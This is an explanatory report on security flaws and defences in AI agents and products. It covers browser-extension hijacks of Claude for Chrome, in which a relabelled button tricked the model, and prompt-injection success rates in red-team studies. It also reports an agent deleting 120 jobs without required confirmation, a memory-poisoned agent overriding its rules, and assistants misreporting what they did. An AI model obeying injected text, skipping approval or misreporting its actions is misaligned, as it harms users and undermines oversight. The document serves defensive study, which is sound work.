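The model is itself a component from a supplier, and most products get it from the same few companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, estimates that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. A defect at one provider could therefore appear in thousands of products at once, even though the companies that made those products did nothing wrong.

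### Ordinary flaws around the model

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude read pages and click buttons on sites where the user is already signed in. The extension accepts messages from the Claude website because the user can start some tasks there, but other extensions can run their own code on that site.

In April 2026 the security firm LayerX reported that the Claude for Chrome extension checked only whether a message came from the Claude website, not which program had sent it. Another extension, even one with no special permissions, could therefore give Claude any instruction. LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed. Its researchers made Claude share a private Google Drive file with an outsider and copy code from a private project. When Claude asked for confirmation, they sent "Yes, proceed" until it went ahead. When Claude refused to share certain files, they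 changed the label on the page's "Share" button to "Request feedback" and told Claude to click that.

The missing check on the sender is a standard web security mistake. Relabelling the button, by contrast, worked because the model relied on the words on the page, which the attacker could edit. It would not work against a conventional program that finds a button by its place in the code.

Anthropic told LayerX on 28 April that it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the extension that accepted the messages. Its 6 May update instead kept that part and added approval steps, which LayerX bypassed. Anthropic also stopped outside code from sending arbitrary instructions, limiting it to nine fixed tasks. Three of these had Claude read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

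#### The forged click

Another firm, Manifold Security, then found that a different extension could still start those tasks. Claude for Chrome waited for a click on a particular button on the Claude website, looked up which task the button stood for, and opened Claude with the matching instructions. Browsers mark every click to show whether a person or code produced it, but Claude for Chrome didn't check the mark. An attacker's extension could create the button, attach one of the nine tasks to it and "click" it, which Manifold did with six lines of code.

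By default, Claude asked for the user's approval before acting, and Manifold scored the vulnerability's severity at 7.7 out of 10. If the user had chosen "Act without asking", the task ran at once, and the score rose to 9.6. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026) reports that one of the tasks had Claude look through the inbox for promotional emails and click their unsubscribe links.

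The attacker could start a task but could no longer choose the instructions. LayerX had also found that code on the website couldn't read the side panel where Claude works, so starting a task didn't give the attacker its results. To steal mail, an attacker would probably have needed a second step, such as sending an email with hidden instructions for Claude to read in the inbox.

Manifold also found that Claude's side panel skipped all permission checks if the address that opened it contained a certain setting. Only Claude for Chrome could build such an address, so attackers couldn't use this directly. But if another flaw let attackers build one, they could remove the approval step that protected most users from the forged click.

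Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. It said that the forged click was part of the problem LayerX had reported, which "remains open pending a complete fix", yet it had marked its internal report on that wider problem as resolved before 9 June. It also said that the permission setting was used only for tasks the user had already told Claude to run unattended. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, examined the code of the 7 July version, eight releases after the one Manifold had tested, and found both flaws still there. Manifold sells security products, but this check came from a third party. By 14 July Anthropic had not released a fix or responded publicly.

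According to Manifold, one extra line of code would have made the extension reject forged clicks. The flaws were the same whichever Claude model the user selected, so a better model would not have removed them.

In August Anthropic took Claude for Chrome out of its trial phase. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* described new defences against instructions hidden in web pages but did not mention the forged click. One defence is a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. That should help against a malicious web page, but probably not against a forged click, because the forged task would look like the user's own request and Claude's actions would match it.

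#### Other agents with the same trouble

In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could also manipulate AI agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

In November researchers at Forever Security went further and used a browser extension to run a program on the user's computer. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes their attack on Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude's desktop app. Dispatch also accepted tasks from anyone signed in to the Claude website, so an extension running there could send them in the user's name. The researchers' extension asked Claude to install a software package. Claude raised doubts about the unfamiliar package but continued after a follow-up message. The approval requests appeared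 on the web page that the extension controlled, and the extension clicked "Allow" once a second. The package then opened the computer's calculator, a harmless stand-in for a criminal's program.

Forever Security had reported this flaw on 14 May, and Anthropic accepted the report as valid but closed it, having already found the flaw itself. In October, the researchers say, Anthropic told them that it aimed to retire Dispatch by the end of the month. The attack still worked in early November. By then Anthropic had closed Dispatch to new users but let some existing users keep it. The researchers know of no real attacks that used the flaw.

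Coding agents often run a few supposedly harmless commands without approval. SmarterArticles reports that Will Vandevanter of the security firm Trail of Bits found that some agents checked a command's name but not its options, some of which can start other programs. Anthropic has fixed related flaws, including one in its coding agent, Claude Code, with a severity score of 8.7. Programmers have known for decades to check everything an outsider can alter, and the repairs are usually small.

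### Stolen accounts and open databases

An intruder with a valid password or access key can get in without exploiting a flaw. Programs use access keys to identify themselves to a model provider, so a thief who copies one can use the model at the owner's expense and may also be able to read stored conversations and files. The LiteLLM attackers were collecting such keys. Attackers can also get them from agents. In a test, a researcher at Aikido Security posted a problem report on the public project page for Google's Gemini coding agent. Hidden instructions in the report led the agent to disclose the project's keys. Google fixed the flaw within four days.

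In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen keys to enter its Azure OpenAI service. The group allegedly resold the access to people who wanted to make images the service was meant to refuse. The customers had left their keys where others could find them, though their products may have been secure.

Sometimes an operator leaves a system unprotected. In the same month, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could read without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat messages and secret keys. DeepSeek closed off access after Wiz contacted the company. The exposed OpenClaw installations of early 2026, which ran on their owners' computers, had a similar problem.

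These are familiar failures with known remedies, such as passwords on databases and keys that expire. AI products can make the damage worse, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't put in a search box, and because one account may now control several machines. Forever Security found personal Claude accounts with Dispatch on its customers' work computers. The researchers argue that an intruder on a badly protected home computer could reach the office machine if the same account is open on both, but they did not demonstrate this.

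### Copying the model

The weights of a model are its most valuable part, and whoever copies them can run the model on his own computers. The developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply, and the thief can retrain the model to answer requests that it used to refuse. He can get the weights by breaking into a server or by bribing someone with access, much as he would steal any other file. (The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the largest models to protect them against this.)

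The best-known leak happened without a break-in, when someone shared the weights of Meta's LLaMA models on a public file-sharing network about a week after Meta gave approved researchers access to them in February 2023. The largest model had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Meta could ask websites to take the files down, but it couldn't get every copy back, and it couldn't disable the remaining copies the way a company can disable a stolen password by changing it.

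An imitator can also learn from a model without seeing its weights, by sending it many questions and training his own model on the answers. Researchers reconstructed the small credit-risk model on BigML in a similar way. A large language model is far too complex to reconstruct like this, but an imitator may be satisfied with a model that does some of the same tasks nearly as well. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of imitating Claude this way through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind the accusation.

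Imitation is difficult to stop because each question may look like one from a paying customer. A provider can limit how many questions each account can send, but the imitator can open more accounts. Imitation is also the hardest of these attacks to describe as a product failure, since the product does what it was built to do and its users lose nothing. It harms the developer's business, and perhaps later the public if the copy has weaker safeguards.

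### Which attacks are new?

The last column of the table counts an attack as old if it would also work on a product without a model.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What is lost | Who can repair it | Old or new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Documents that a developer collects and keeps (250 in the gibberish experiment) | Reliable behaviour when the trigger appears | The model's developer, possibly by retraining | New |
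| Malicious model file | Someone who downloads and loads it | Control of that computer | The sharing site and the company loading the file, by using safer formats | Old |
| Compromised package | A way to publish under the supplier's name | Keys and passwords on every computer that installs it | The supplier and the catalogue; customers must replace their keys | Old |
| Malicious connector | A user who installs it | Whatever the user's other tools can reach | The assistant's maker, in part | Old trick combined with prompt injection |
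| Flaw in an extension or app | For the forged click, another extension on the Claude website | Control over some of the agent's actions in the user's accounts | The product's maker | Mostly old |
| Stolen account or open database | A key or password, or only the database's address | Conversations, files and the cost of use | The account's owner or the server's operator | Old |
| Theft of weights | Access to the developer's servers or staff | The model itself | Nobody, once a copy is out | Old method, new target |
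| Mass querying | Many accounts and money for queries | Part of the model's commercial value | The provider can slow it down | New |

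## How often do attacks succeed, and are criminals using them?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far. These attacks show what can happen to a product, but a company choosing an email assistant also needs to know how likely an attack is to succeed. Laboratory tests give success rates, but only for the models and attacks the testers chose. Demonstrations against products on sale show that an attack works outside the laboratory, but rarely measure how often. There is least evidence about criminals' use of these attacks, and much of it comes from companies that sell protection against them.

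### Success rates in the laboratory

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in indirect prompt injection, designed with the UK and US government institutes that test AI and with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 464 participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 models, in 41 scenarios, for $40,000 in prizes. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do what the attacker wanted and hide this from the user. Participants made more than 272,000 attempts, and over 8,000 (about 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

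These percentages probably understate how often a competent attacker could succeed. They include every draft participants tried while learning what worked. A criminal can test drafts on his own account and send victims only the version that worked there.

In October, OpenAI reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 97.13% for resisting indirect injection and 99.99% for resisting direct injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded in 2.87% of cases and direct ones in 0.01%. The two tests may not have been equally hard, but the indirect score is the one that matters for an assistant that reads strangers' email. To estimate the risk from that score, a buyer would also need to know how many scenarios OpenAI used and how many tries the attacker had at each.

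Some developers now test their models against an automated attacker. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan collected 85 recorded sessions of coding agents and personal agents. In each session, Gray Swan picked a place where any outsider could have put text of any length. Its attack program, Shade, wrote an injection for that place, and the testers replayed the session from there with the model under test. An attack counted as a success if the model carried out the attacker's task in a single turn.

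This makes tests easy to repeat but leaves out attacks that take several steps. The report also warns against using the results to compare models. Shade had trained against Anthropic's Claude models, so it may be better at attacking those, and a model can behave oddly when it continues a session that a different model began.

Long, difficult tasks may expose weaknesses that short ones miss. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. Published success rates can differ widely even if all are accurate, because security firms have a reason to report high rates, model developers have a reason to report low ones, and both choose their own test scenarios.

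A fixed list of attacks also makes a model look safer than it is, because real attackers change their approach when something fails. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which one model attacks another over several rounds. The attacking model adjusts after each reply, while the defending model starts afresh every round. In the first round alone, between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded, so almost every defender would have passed a test that stopped there. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation concluded from its agent-hijacking experiments that evaluations need to adapt, since a system that stops known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

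*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) applies the same principle in a method drawn from an October study of 14 models. The method uses adaptive attacks and changes one variable at a time, so that a tester can tell whether the model or something around it made the difference. In Microsoft's email experiment, the developer's instructions made the difference.

### Why 1% is a high rate

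An attacker can usually try again, so an attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed eventually. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
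|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (most resistant model in the competition) | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3% (competition average) | 26% | 95% |
| 8.5% (least resistant model) | 59% | Over 99.9% |

Sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing. *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that using a web page can be cheaper still, because the attacker plants the text once and it can then affect every agent that reads the page, every time.

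The calculation's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent, meaning that one result has no bearing on the next. Suppose 1% of assistants always obey a certain email and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but someone who sends that email to a single assistant 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not 63%. Testers run into a similar problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a long list of successful attacks may be one attack repeated.

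Attackers who learn from failure do better than the formula predicts. SmarterArticles reports that the security firm Cymulate got Claude itself to explain why an injection had failed and suggest improvements. In another large public competition, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents, and again about 3% succeeded. Researchers then tried some of the most effective attacks on 19 models, and nearly all the agents broke their rules on most tasks within 10 to 100 tries.

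Whether attempts succeed independently matters less to a thief who doesn't care whom he robs. If he sends one email to each of 10,000 assistants and the 1% rate holds for them, he can expect 100 successes on average, whether or not the results are linked. But if all the assistants are the same product, the results may be linked so closely that an email works on nearly all of them or on none.

The same arithmetic applies to a perfect score, such as the 720 failed attempts on Anthropic's coding agent. If the attempts were independent, an agent that attacks truly hijack 0.4% of the time would still have had about a 6% chance of passing that test, and an attacker with 100 tries would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides closer to 72 observations, one per scenario, and even a 4% success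 rate could have gone undetected. The score is good evidence that the agent is hard to hijack, but it can't establish that the risk is negligible for a product with millions of users.

### Demonstrations against live products

Researchers keep finding attacks, such as EchoLeak, that work on products people already use. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, and another poisoned an agent's memory.

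Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from a large security company, describes a gradual attack on an AI agent's memory. An ordinary user of the chat service Discord sent a series of messages to an OpenClaw agent, which stored notes from them. Eventually the agent put this user's requests above its own rules and ran a fake system update that gave the user control of the computer. The agent had refused the same command before the messages changed its memory, so a test with a single message would have recorded a failed attack.

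In another controlled test, a single malicious calendar invitation was enough to make Perplexity's Comet browser give up a user's saved passwords.

Such demonstrations prove that a product has a weakness, but they don't give a success rate because researchers seldom publish the attacks that failed. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* is an exception that reports the failures too. The site's staff gave 12 consumer assistants a link to a page with a hidden instruction. They judged the results from their server's logs because assistants had misreported their own behaviour in two earlier tests. One assistant obeyed the instruction, and three warned the user about it. Search Engine World is a marketing site, not a security laboratory, and a skilled attacker would have kept rewriting the instruction for the assistants that ignored it. Still, the result suggests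 that a hidden line on a web page no longer works on most consumer assistants.

### Did only 11% of agents withstand a hostile document?

Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported on a review of 100 agents that companies can buy or download. The reviewers did not send the agents a document, so the article's June 2026 headline, that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document", does not describe a test result.

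The figure comes from *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026). Adversa AI, which sells security for AI systems, published the review with contributors from elsewhere in the industry. The reviewers worked from vendors' documentation, published vulnerabilities and other people's research. Adversa AI states that the review is "not a penetration test".

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes three scores for each agent. The first, from 1 to 10, rates its attack surface, including the outside data it reads, its memory and its tools. The second, from 0 to 15, rates its defences, with up to three points for each of five kinds of control. The third measures how much damage the agent could do if hijacked. The 11%, which the reviewers call "Fortified Leaders", are the agents with an attack surface score of at least 5 and a defence score of at least 7.

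An agent can therefore miss the top group by having too few features. A further 33% of the agents reached the same defence score with a smaller attack surface, so 44% met the reviewers' standard for adequate defence. Some of the remaining 56% may be better protected than they look. The reviewers scored each product with its default settings and gave full marks only for defences that outsiders can verify, so a company that keeps its safeguards secret loses points.

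Oddly, the rules can also give a well-defended agent a better overall score after a vulnerability is published. The vulnerability raises the agent's attack-surface score, which for a well-defended agent raises the overall score, where higher is better. For example, an agent with 4.9 for attack surface, 9 for defences and 6 for potential damage has an overall score of 6.85. If researchers then publish a severe flaw in how it handles outside data, its attack-surface score can rise to 5.46 and its overall score to 6.89. The agent would also move up into the Fortified Leaders group, unless the reviewers lowered its defence score because of the flaw.

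The headline seems to combine the 11% with a separate claim by Neelou and colleagues that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production. That claim is based on Willison's three conditions for data theft, which Adversa AI found in 98% of the agents as sold. An agent that meets the conditions could leak data if someone hijacked it, but the review didn't measure how often an attacker would manage to do so.

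### Signs of criminal interest

According to Check Point's July 2026 report, the detection rate for long malicious prompts rose fivefold between March and May, reaching nearly 1% of everything the company observed in May, while the rate for short ones stayed about the same. Check Point Research reasonably infers that the increase was mostly indirect prompt injection, because documents and web pages are long and typed requests are usually short. The report is the source of a widely repeated claim that indirect prompt injection rose fivefold, but that claim depends on inferring the type of attack from prompt length.

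A detection means that a filter classified some text as malicious. It doesn't show that a criminal wrote the text, that the assistant would have followed it, or that anyone lost anything. When real attacks are rare, false alarms can also make up a large share of detections. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200, false alarms would come to about 0.5% of all prompts, or half of the May figure. Check Point also notes that prompts now contain more outside material because more companies use agents, so some of the increase may come from what agents read rather than from more people attacking them.

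Other evidence in the same report shows that people are planting instructions for AI systems, though often for commercial reasons. A study that scanned 1.2 billion web addresses found about 15,300 planted instructions, or roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that human visitors don't see. Marketers and website owners planted some of them to make AI tools describe a product favourably. Microsoft found 50 cases, involving 31 companies, of instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" links, so that one click made an assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Even when the motive is commercial, such a link allows an outsider to alter the assistant's memory.

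A few cases are plainly criminal in purpose. Check Point Research cites ten verified examples aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also documents injections found on the open web, including a scam page with instructions telling AI systems that check advertisements to approve it. These cases show what the attackers wanted, but it is harder to discover whether they succeeded.

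Criminals have also begun to sell tools for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The invitations are the most worrying because some calendars add them before the user accepts, and an assistant may read them there. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) reports on the same tools, but it relies on Proofpoint's research and so isn't independent evidence.

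The advertisements don't prove that the products work. Proofpoint calls the techniques "still experimental" and doubts that an agent would process the instructions in one of the sample PDFs. It also suggests, plausibly, that most criminals have not changed their methods because tricking people still works very well. Buyers on these forums have been disappointed before. According to Check Point Research, users of chatbots built for crime, such as WormGPT, found them technically weak, and an intruder later exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 WormGPT customers.

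### Where the losses are clearer

Criminals have done more visible damage by exploiting ordinary security weaknesses around AI products. In the Bissa Scanner campaign, thieves collected login details for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers from more than 30,000 configuration files that developers had left exposed online. Other criminals buy such logins and use the AI service at the owner's expense. In the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign, attackers took over unsecured groups of computers running AI software and used them to mine cryptocurrency, so the owners lost computing power they were paying for.

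Criminals have also used marketplaces for agent add-ons to steal from users. The attackers behind ClawHavoc placed 44 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's store, where users downloaded them more than 12,500 times. Each download installed a program that steals passwords and keys. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, since one person may install several add-ons.

Estimates of the cost of prompt injection are easier to find than cases with a named victim and a confirmed loss. Cross quotes an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection. Readers can't check such an average against particular incidents, and it is hard to reconcile with Proofpoint's judgment that reporting on the technique has come overwhelmingly from research and speculation, with little exploitation observed in the wild.

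Some losses may also go unrecognised. Neelou and colleagues point out that an agent acts under its owner's identity, so an attacker who steers it leaves an audit trail that looks normal. After a theft through an email assistant, the company's logs might record only that an employee's assistant opened a file it was allowed to open and sent a message from the employee's account. An investigator who didn't think to look for the attacker's email could easily blame the employee.

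## Can developers remove the weakness, or only limit the harm?

Programmers know how to fix most ordinary flaws around an AI product. For example, they can put a password on an open database, or add a line of code to a browser extension so that it rejects forged clicks. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix. Developers can make it rarer and limit what an attacker gains from it, but the most effective measures also tend to make the product less useful.

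### Why nobody has a patch

SQL injection was once a very common way to break into websites. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many sites relied on databases and few had protected them, and better defaults made the attack rare only after a decade of data leaks. The fix keeps the visitor's text separate from the command. It does not depend on recognising an attack, so it also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

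Language models have no such separation between instructions and data. Developers can mark outside text as data or train the model to prioritize their instructions, but the model may still confuse the two. David C therefore advised developers in December 2025 to reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection instead of hoping for a fix.

*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a June talk by Ariel Fogel of the firm Pillar Security. Fogel contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), known for its rankings of software security risks. Fogel used the same reasoning, calling prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem because nothing reliably enforces different privileges for the developer's instructions, the user's request and retrieved documents.

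Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove part of this argument. Suppose an assistant receives the same text twice, once from the user's manager and once from a stranger who copied it. Only the manager has the right to order the action in the text. A defence that uses only the text, and always gives the same answer to the same text, must either allow both requests or refuse both, so the assistant will either obey the stranger or disobey the manager. To distinguish the two requests, the defence needs information from outside the model about who the text came from.

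The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often an outside attacker would succeed against a good model, or that every future kind of model must have the same weakness. In July 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A reader replied that the paper Schneier had linked to was about jailbreaks, and that other designs seemed possible. The objection is fair, but developers have to protect the models they have now.

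### The case that the problem is shrinking

A developer may not need a guarantee if attacks almost never work, and the best models have become much harder to hijack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in a test of indirect injection, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark was the most resistant, but attacks still succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that its later Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model yet on this test.

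If fifteen attempts were independent and each had a 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time, so the results seem to have been somewhat correlated. This helps the defender because a scenario that withstands the first few attacks is more likely to withstand the rest.

The results for browser agents look better still. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result depended on two layers of software around the model, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model. Even with both layers, 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true success rate of about 2%.

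There has been real progress, and some of it comes from combining defences. But the figures cover only particular attackers, and others may try harder.

### What happened when attackers adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Attackers' reported success rates against most of these defences had been near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

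The earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks, or general attack programs not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose a method to suit each defence and kept revising their attacks as results came in. Some attackers were programs and others were people, including more than 500 in an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

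These rates don't predict how often a criminal would succeed against a commercial product. The researchers allowed themselves large amounts of computing power, and when they attacked detectors, their program had access to the detector's confidence scores. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant would usually know much less. But the study shows that the original near-zero results were poor evidence of safety. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in a test never proves that it is robust.

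All 12 defences relied on the model resisting an attack or on something detecting it. None confined the model to a plan made before it read the attacker's text.

### Training the model to resist

Developers train a model against prompt injection by collecting attacks that work and retraining the model to ignore them while still finishing the user's task. The trained model needs no extra software when it runs. But for one such model, Meta SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96% when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defence.

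*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, as sources of training material. The researchers ran each tool against two small models on 560 practice tasks and kept every attack that worked, of which PISmith found more. They then retrained each model on one tool's attacks at a time, using either fine-tuning, in which the model copies recorded examples of correct behaviour, or reinforcement learning, in which it earns a reward for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker.

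The final test used 40 different tasks and three kinds of attack not used in the training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (4,282 attacks) | 47.5% (7,132 attacks) |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (4,282) | 12.5% (7,132) |
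| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (1,671) | 27.5% (1,783) |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (1,671) | 20.0% (1,783) |

In three of the four comparisons, the model trained on the larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack than the same model trained on the smaller one. The comparison is not with a model that had no such training. Only the first difference is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The others are one or two tasks out of 40, and the two Llama collections are almost the same size. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates are higher than a random set of tasks would give.

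The likely explanation is that attack tools are rewarded for success, so once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it in different words. He and colleagues built a third tool that was also rewarded for finding new kinds of tricks. It produced the largest collection, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-8B, yet training on that collection gave the lowest rates in all four settings, from 2.5% to 20%. Having more attacks did no harm when they were also more varied. A vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks therefore means little unless the vendor can also say how many different methods they represent.

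Training can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. With no attack present, Llama-8B completed 40% of them before fine-tuning and about 16% after fine-tuning on either of the first two collections. He and colleagues suggest that such a model learns to stop whenever a document contains anything phrased as an order. An email assistant trained this way might refuse to process a message that says "please confirm by Friday".

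Their full method, PIPETTE, avoids much of this loss by also giving feedback on individual tokens, so that the model can learn which part of a response went wrong. Qwen3-4B then completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. The researchers tested three models against attackers who kept revising their text, and at most 10% of attacks succeeded on any of them. The largest improvement was on GPT-OSS-20B, where the attack success rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. However, a small model wrote these attacks without being told how PIPETTE worked, so Nasr and colleagues would want a harder test before calling the method robust.

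A company that builds its email assistant on someone else's model may be unable to retrain that model. It then depends on whatever resistance to attacks its supplier has achieved, and a new version may behave differently.

### Screening the text

A classifier can examine each email before the main model sees it and remove anything that looks like an attack. A company can add one to an existing product, whatever model it uses. The EchoLeak researchers got past Microsoft's classifier by writing as if to a human reader. Nasr and colleagues tested four such detectors and beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. They still consider detectors worth having because these tools stop some cruder attacks.

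A classifier strict enough to catch a politely worded attack will also stop many genuine requests. When it catches an attack, it may also discard information the user needed. In tests by He and colleagues, a detector called PromptGuard cut the average success rate of attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33% to 10%. But the share of attacked tasks in which the agent still finished the user's work fell from 44% to 26%, because the detector discards the whole of any text it flags. For example, if somebody hides an instruction in an email thread that contains a customer's order, flagging the thread blocks the attack but also discards the order, so the customer doesn't get the goods.

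David C warns particularly against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording, and advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He considers detailed logs more useful, because an attacker will probably need several tries, and a series of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

### Asking the user

A product can also ask for permission before it does anything risky. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", which Fogel discussed in his talk, an agent may meet any two of Willison's three conditions for data theft in one session, but it needs a human's approval to meet all three. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the conditions.

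Approving actions takes up time the assistant was supposed to save the user. Someone who confirms 50 harmless actions a day will probably stop reading the requests. Even a careful user can approve a theft if the request shows the recipient's name but not the text of the message, or if the message looks ordinary.

What enforces the approval also matters. In an automated audit before its release, Opus 5 was reminded that it needed the user's confirmation, in the current turn, before deleting any data. In reasoning that Anthropic published, the model quoted the reminder but treated the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient. It then deleted 120 jobs, with no attacker involved. Opus 5 did at least as well as the models Anthropic compared it with on a measure of how often models proceed without required approval, so a developer could not easily have found a better-behaved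 model.

The rule failed because it was only more text for the model to interpret. If the software had blocked the delete command until the user clicked a button, the model's interpretation would not have mattered. This protection also requires that an attacker can't click the button. In the Dispatch attack, a malicious browser extension clicked such a button once a second.

### Limits outside the model

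Software outside the model can restrict what the assistant does, even when no one has noticed an attack. David C thinks developers should concentrate on such limits instead of relying on keeping malicious text away from the model. He repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that has read a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let a stranger do.

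#### CaMeL and the email assistant

Google DeepMind introduced a more flexible design, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for checking CaMeL's plans before they run, traces the design to two older ideas: Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models, and the use of capabilities, which Hardy recommended for the confused compiler.

Suppose a user tells the email assistant, "Find the supplier's latest email and send the delivery date to Martin." *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL handles such a request. A planning model receives the user's words and a description of the available tools, but no email. It writes a short program to find the email, extract the date and send it to Martin. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and passes it to a second model, which has no access to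 sensitive tools. The second model returns a date, and the interpreter puts it into the message to Martin without showing it to the planning model.

Suppose the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the company's source code. The second model may well try to follow it, but it can't forward anything. The planning model never receives the instruction, so the instruction can't affect it, and its program has no step for forwarding code. The attacker can still make the second model return a false delivery date, which Martin may believe.

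CaMeL's interpreter also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before running a tool, it checks this information against the company's rules, so it could block an email to an outsider that contains text from a confidential contract. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a simpler barrier around the assistant isn't enough, because if the assistant is allowed to send email at all, an attacker can hide stolen data in a plausible message.

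In effect, CaMeL restores the separation that protects databases, but it does so around the models and not inside them.

#### What the separation costs

The planning model must choose the steps before the email is read. This works for the delivery date but not for "Deal with the requests in this morning's email", because the right steps depend on what the requests are. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes this as a fundamental limit of such designs. This limit rules out some of the tasks people most want to hand over.

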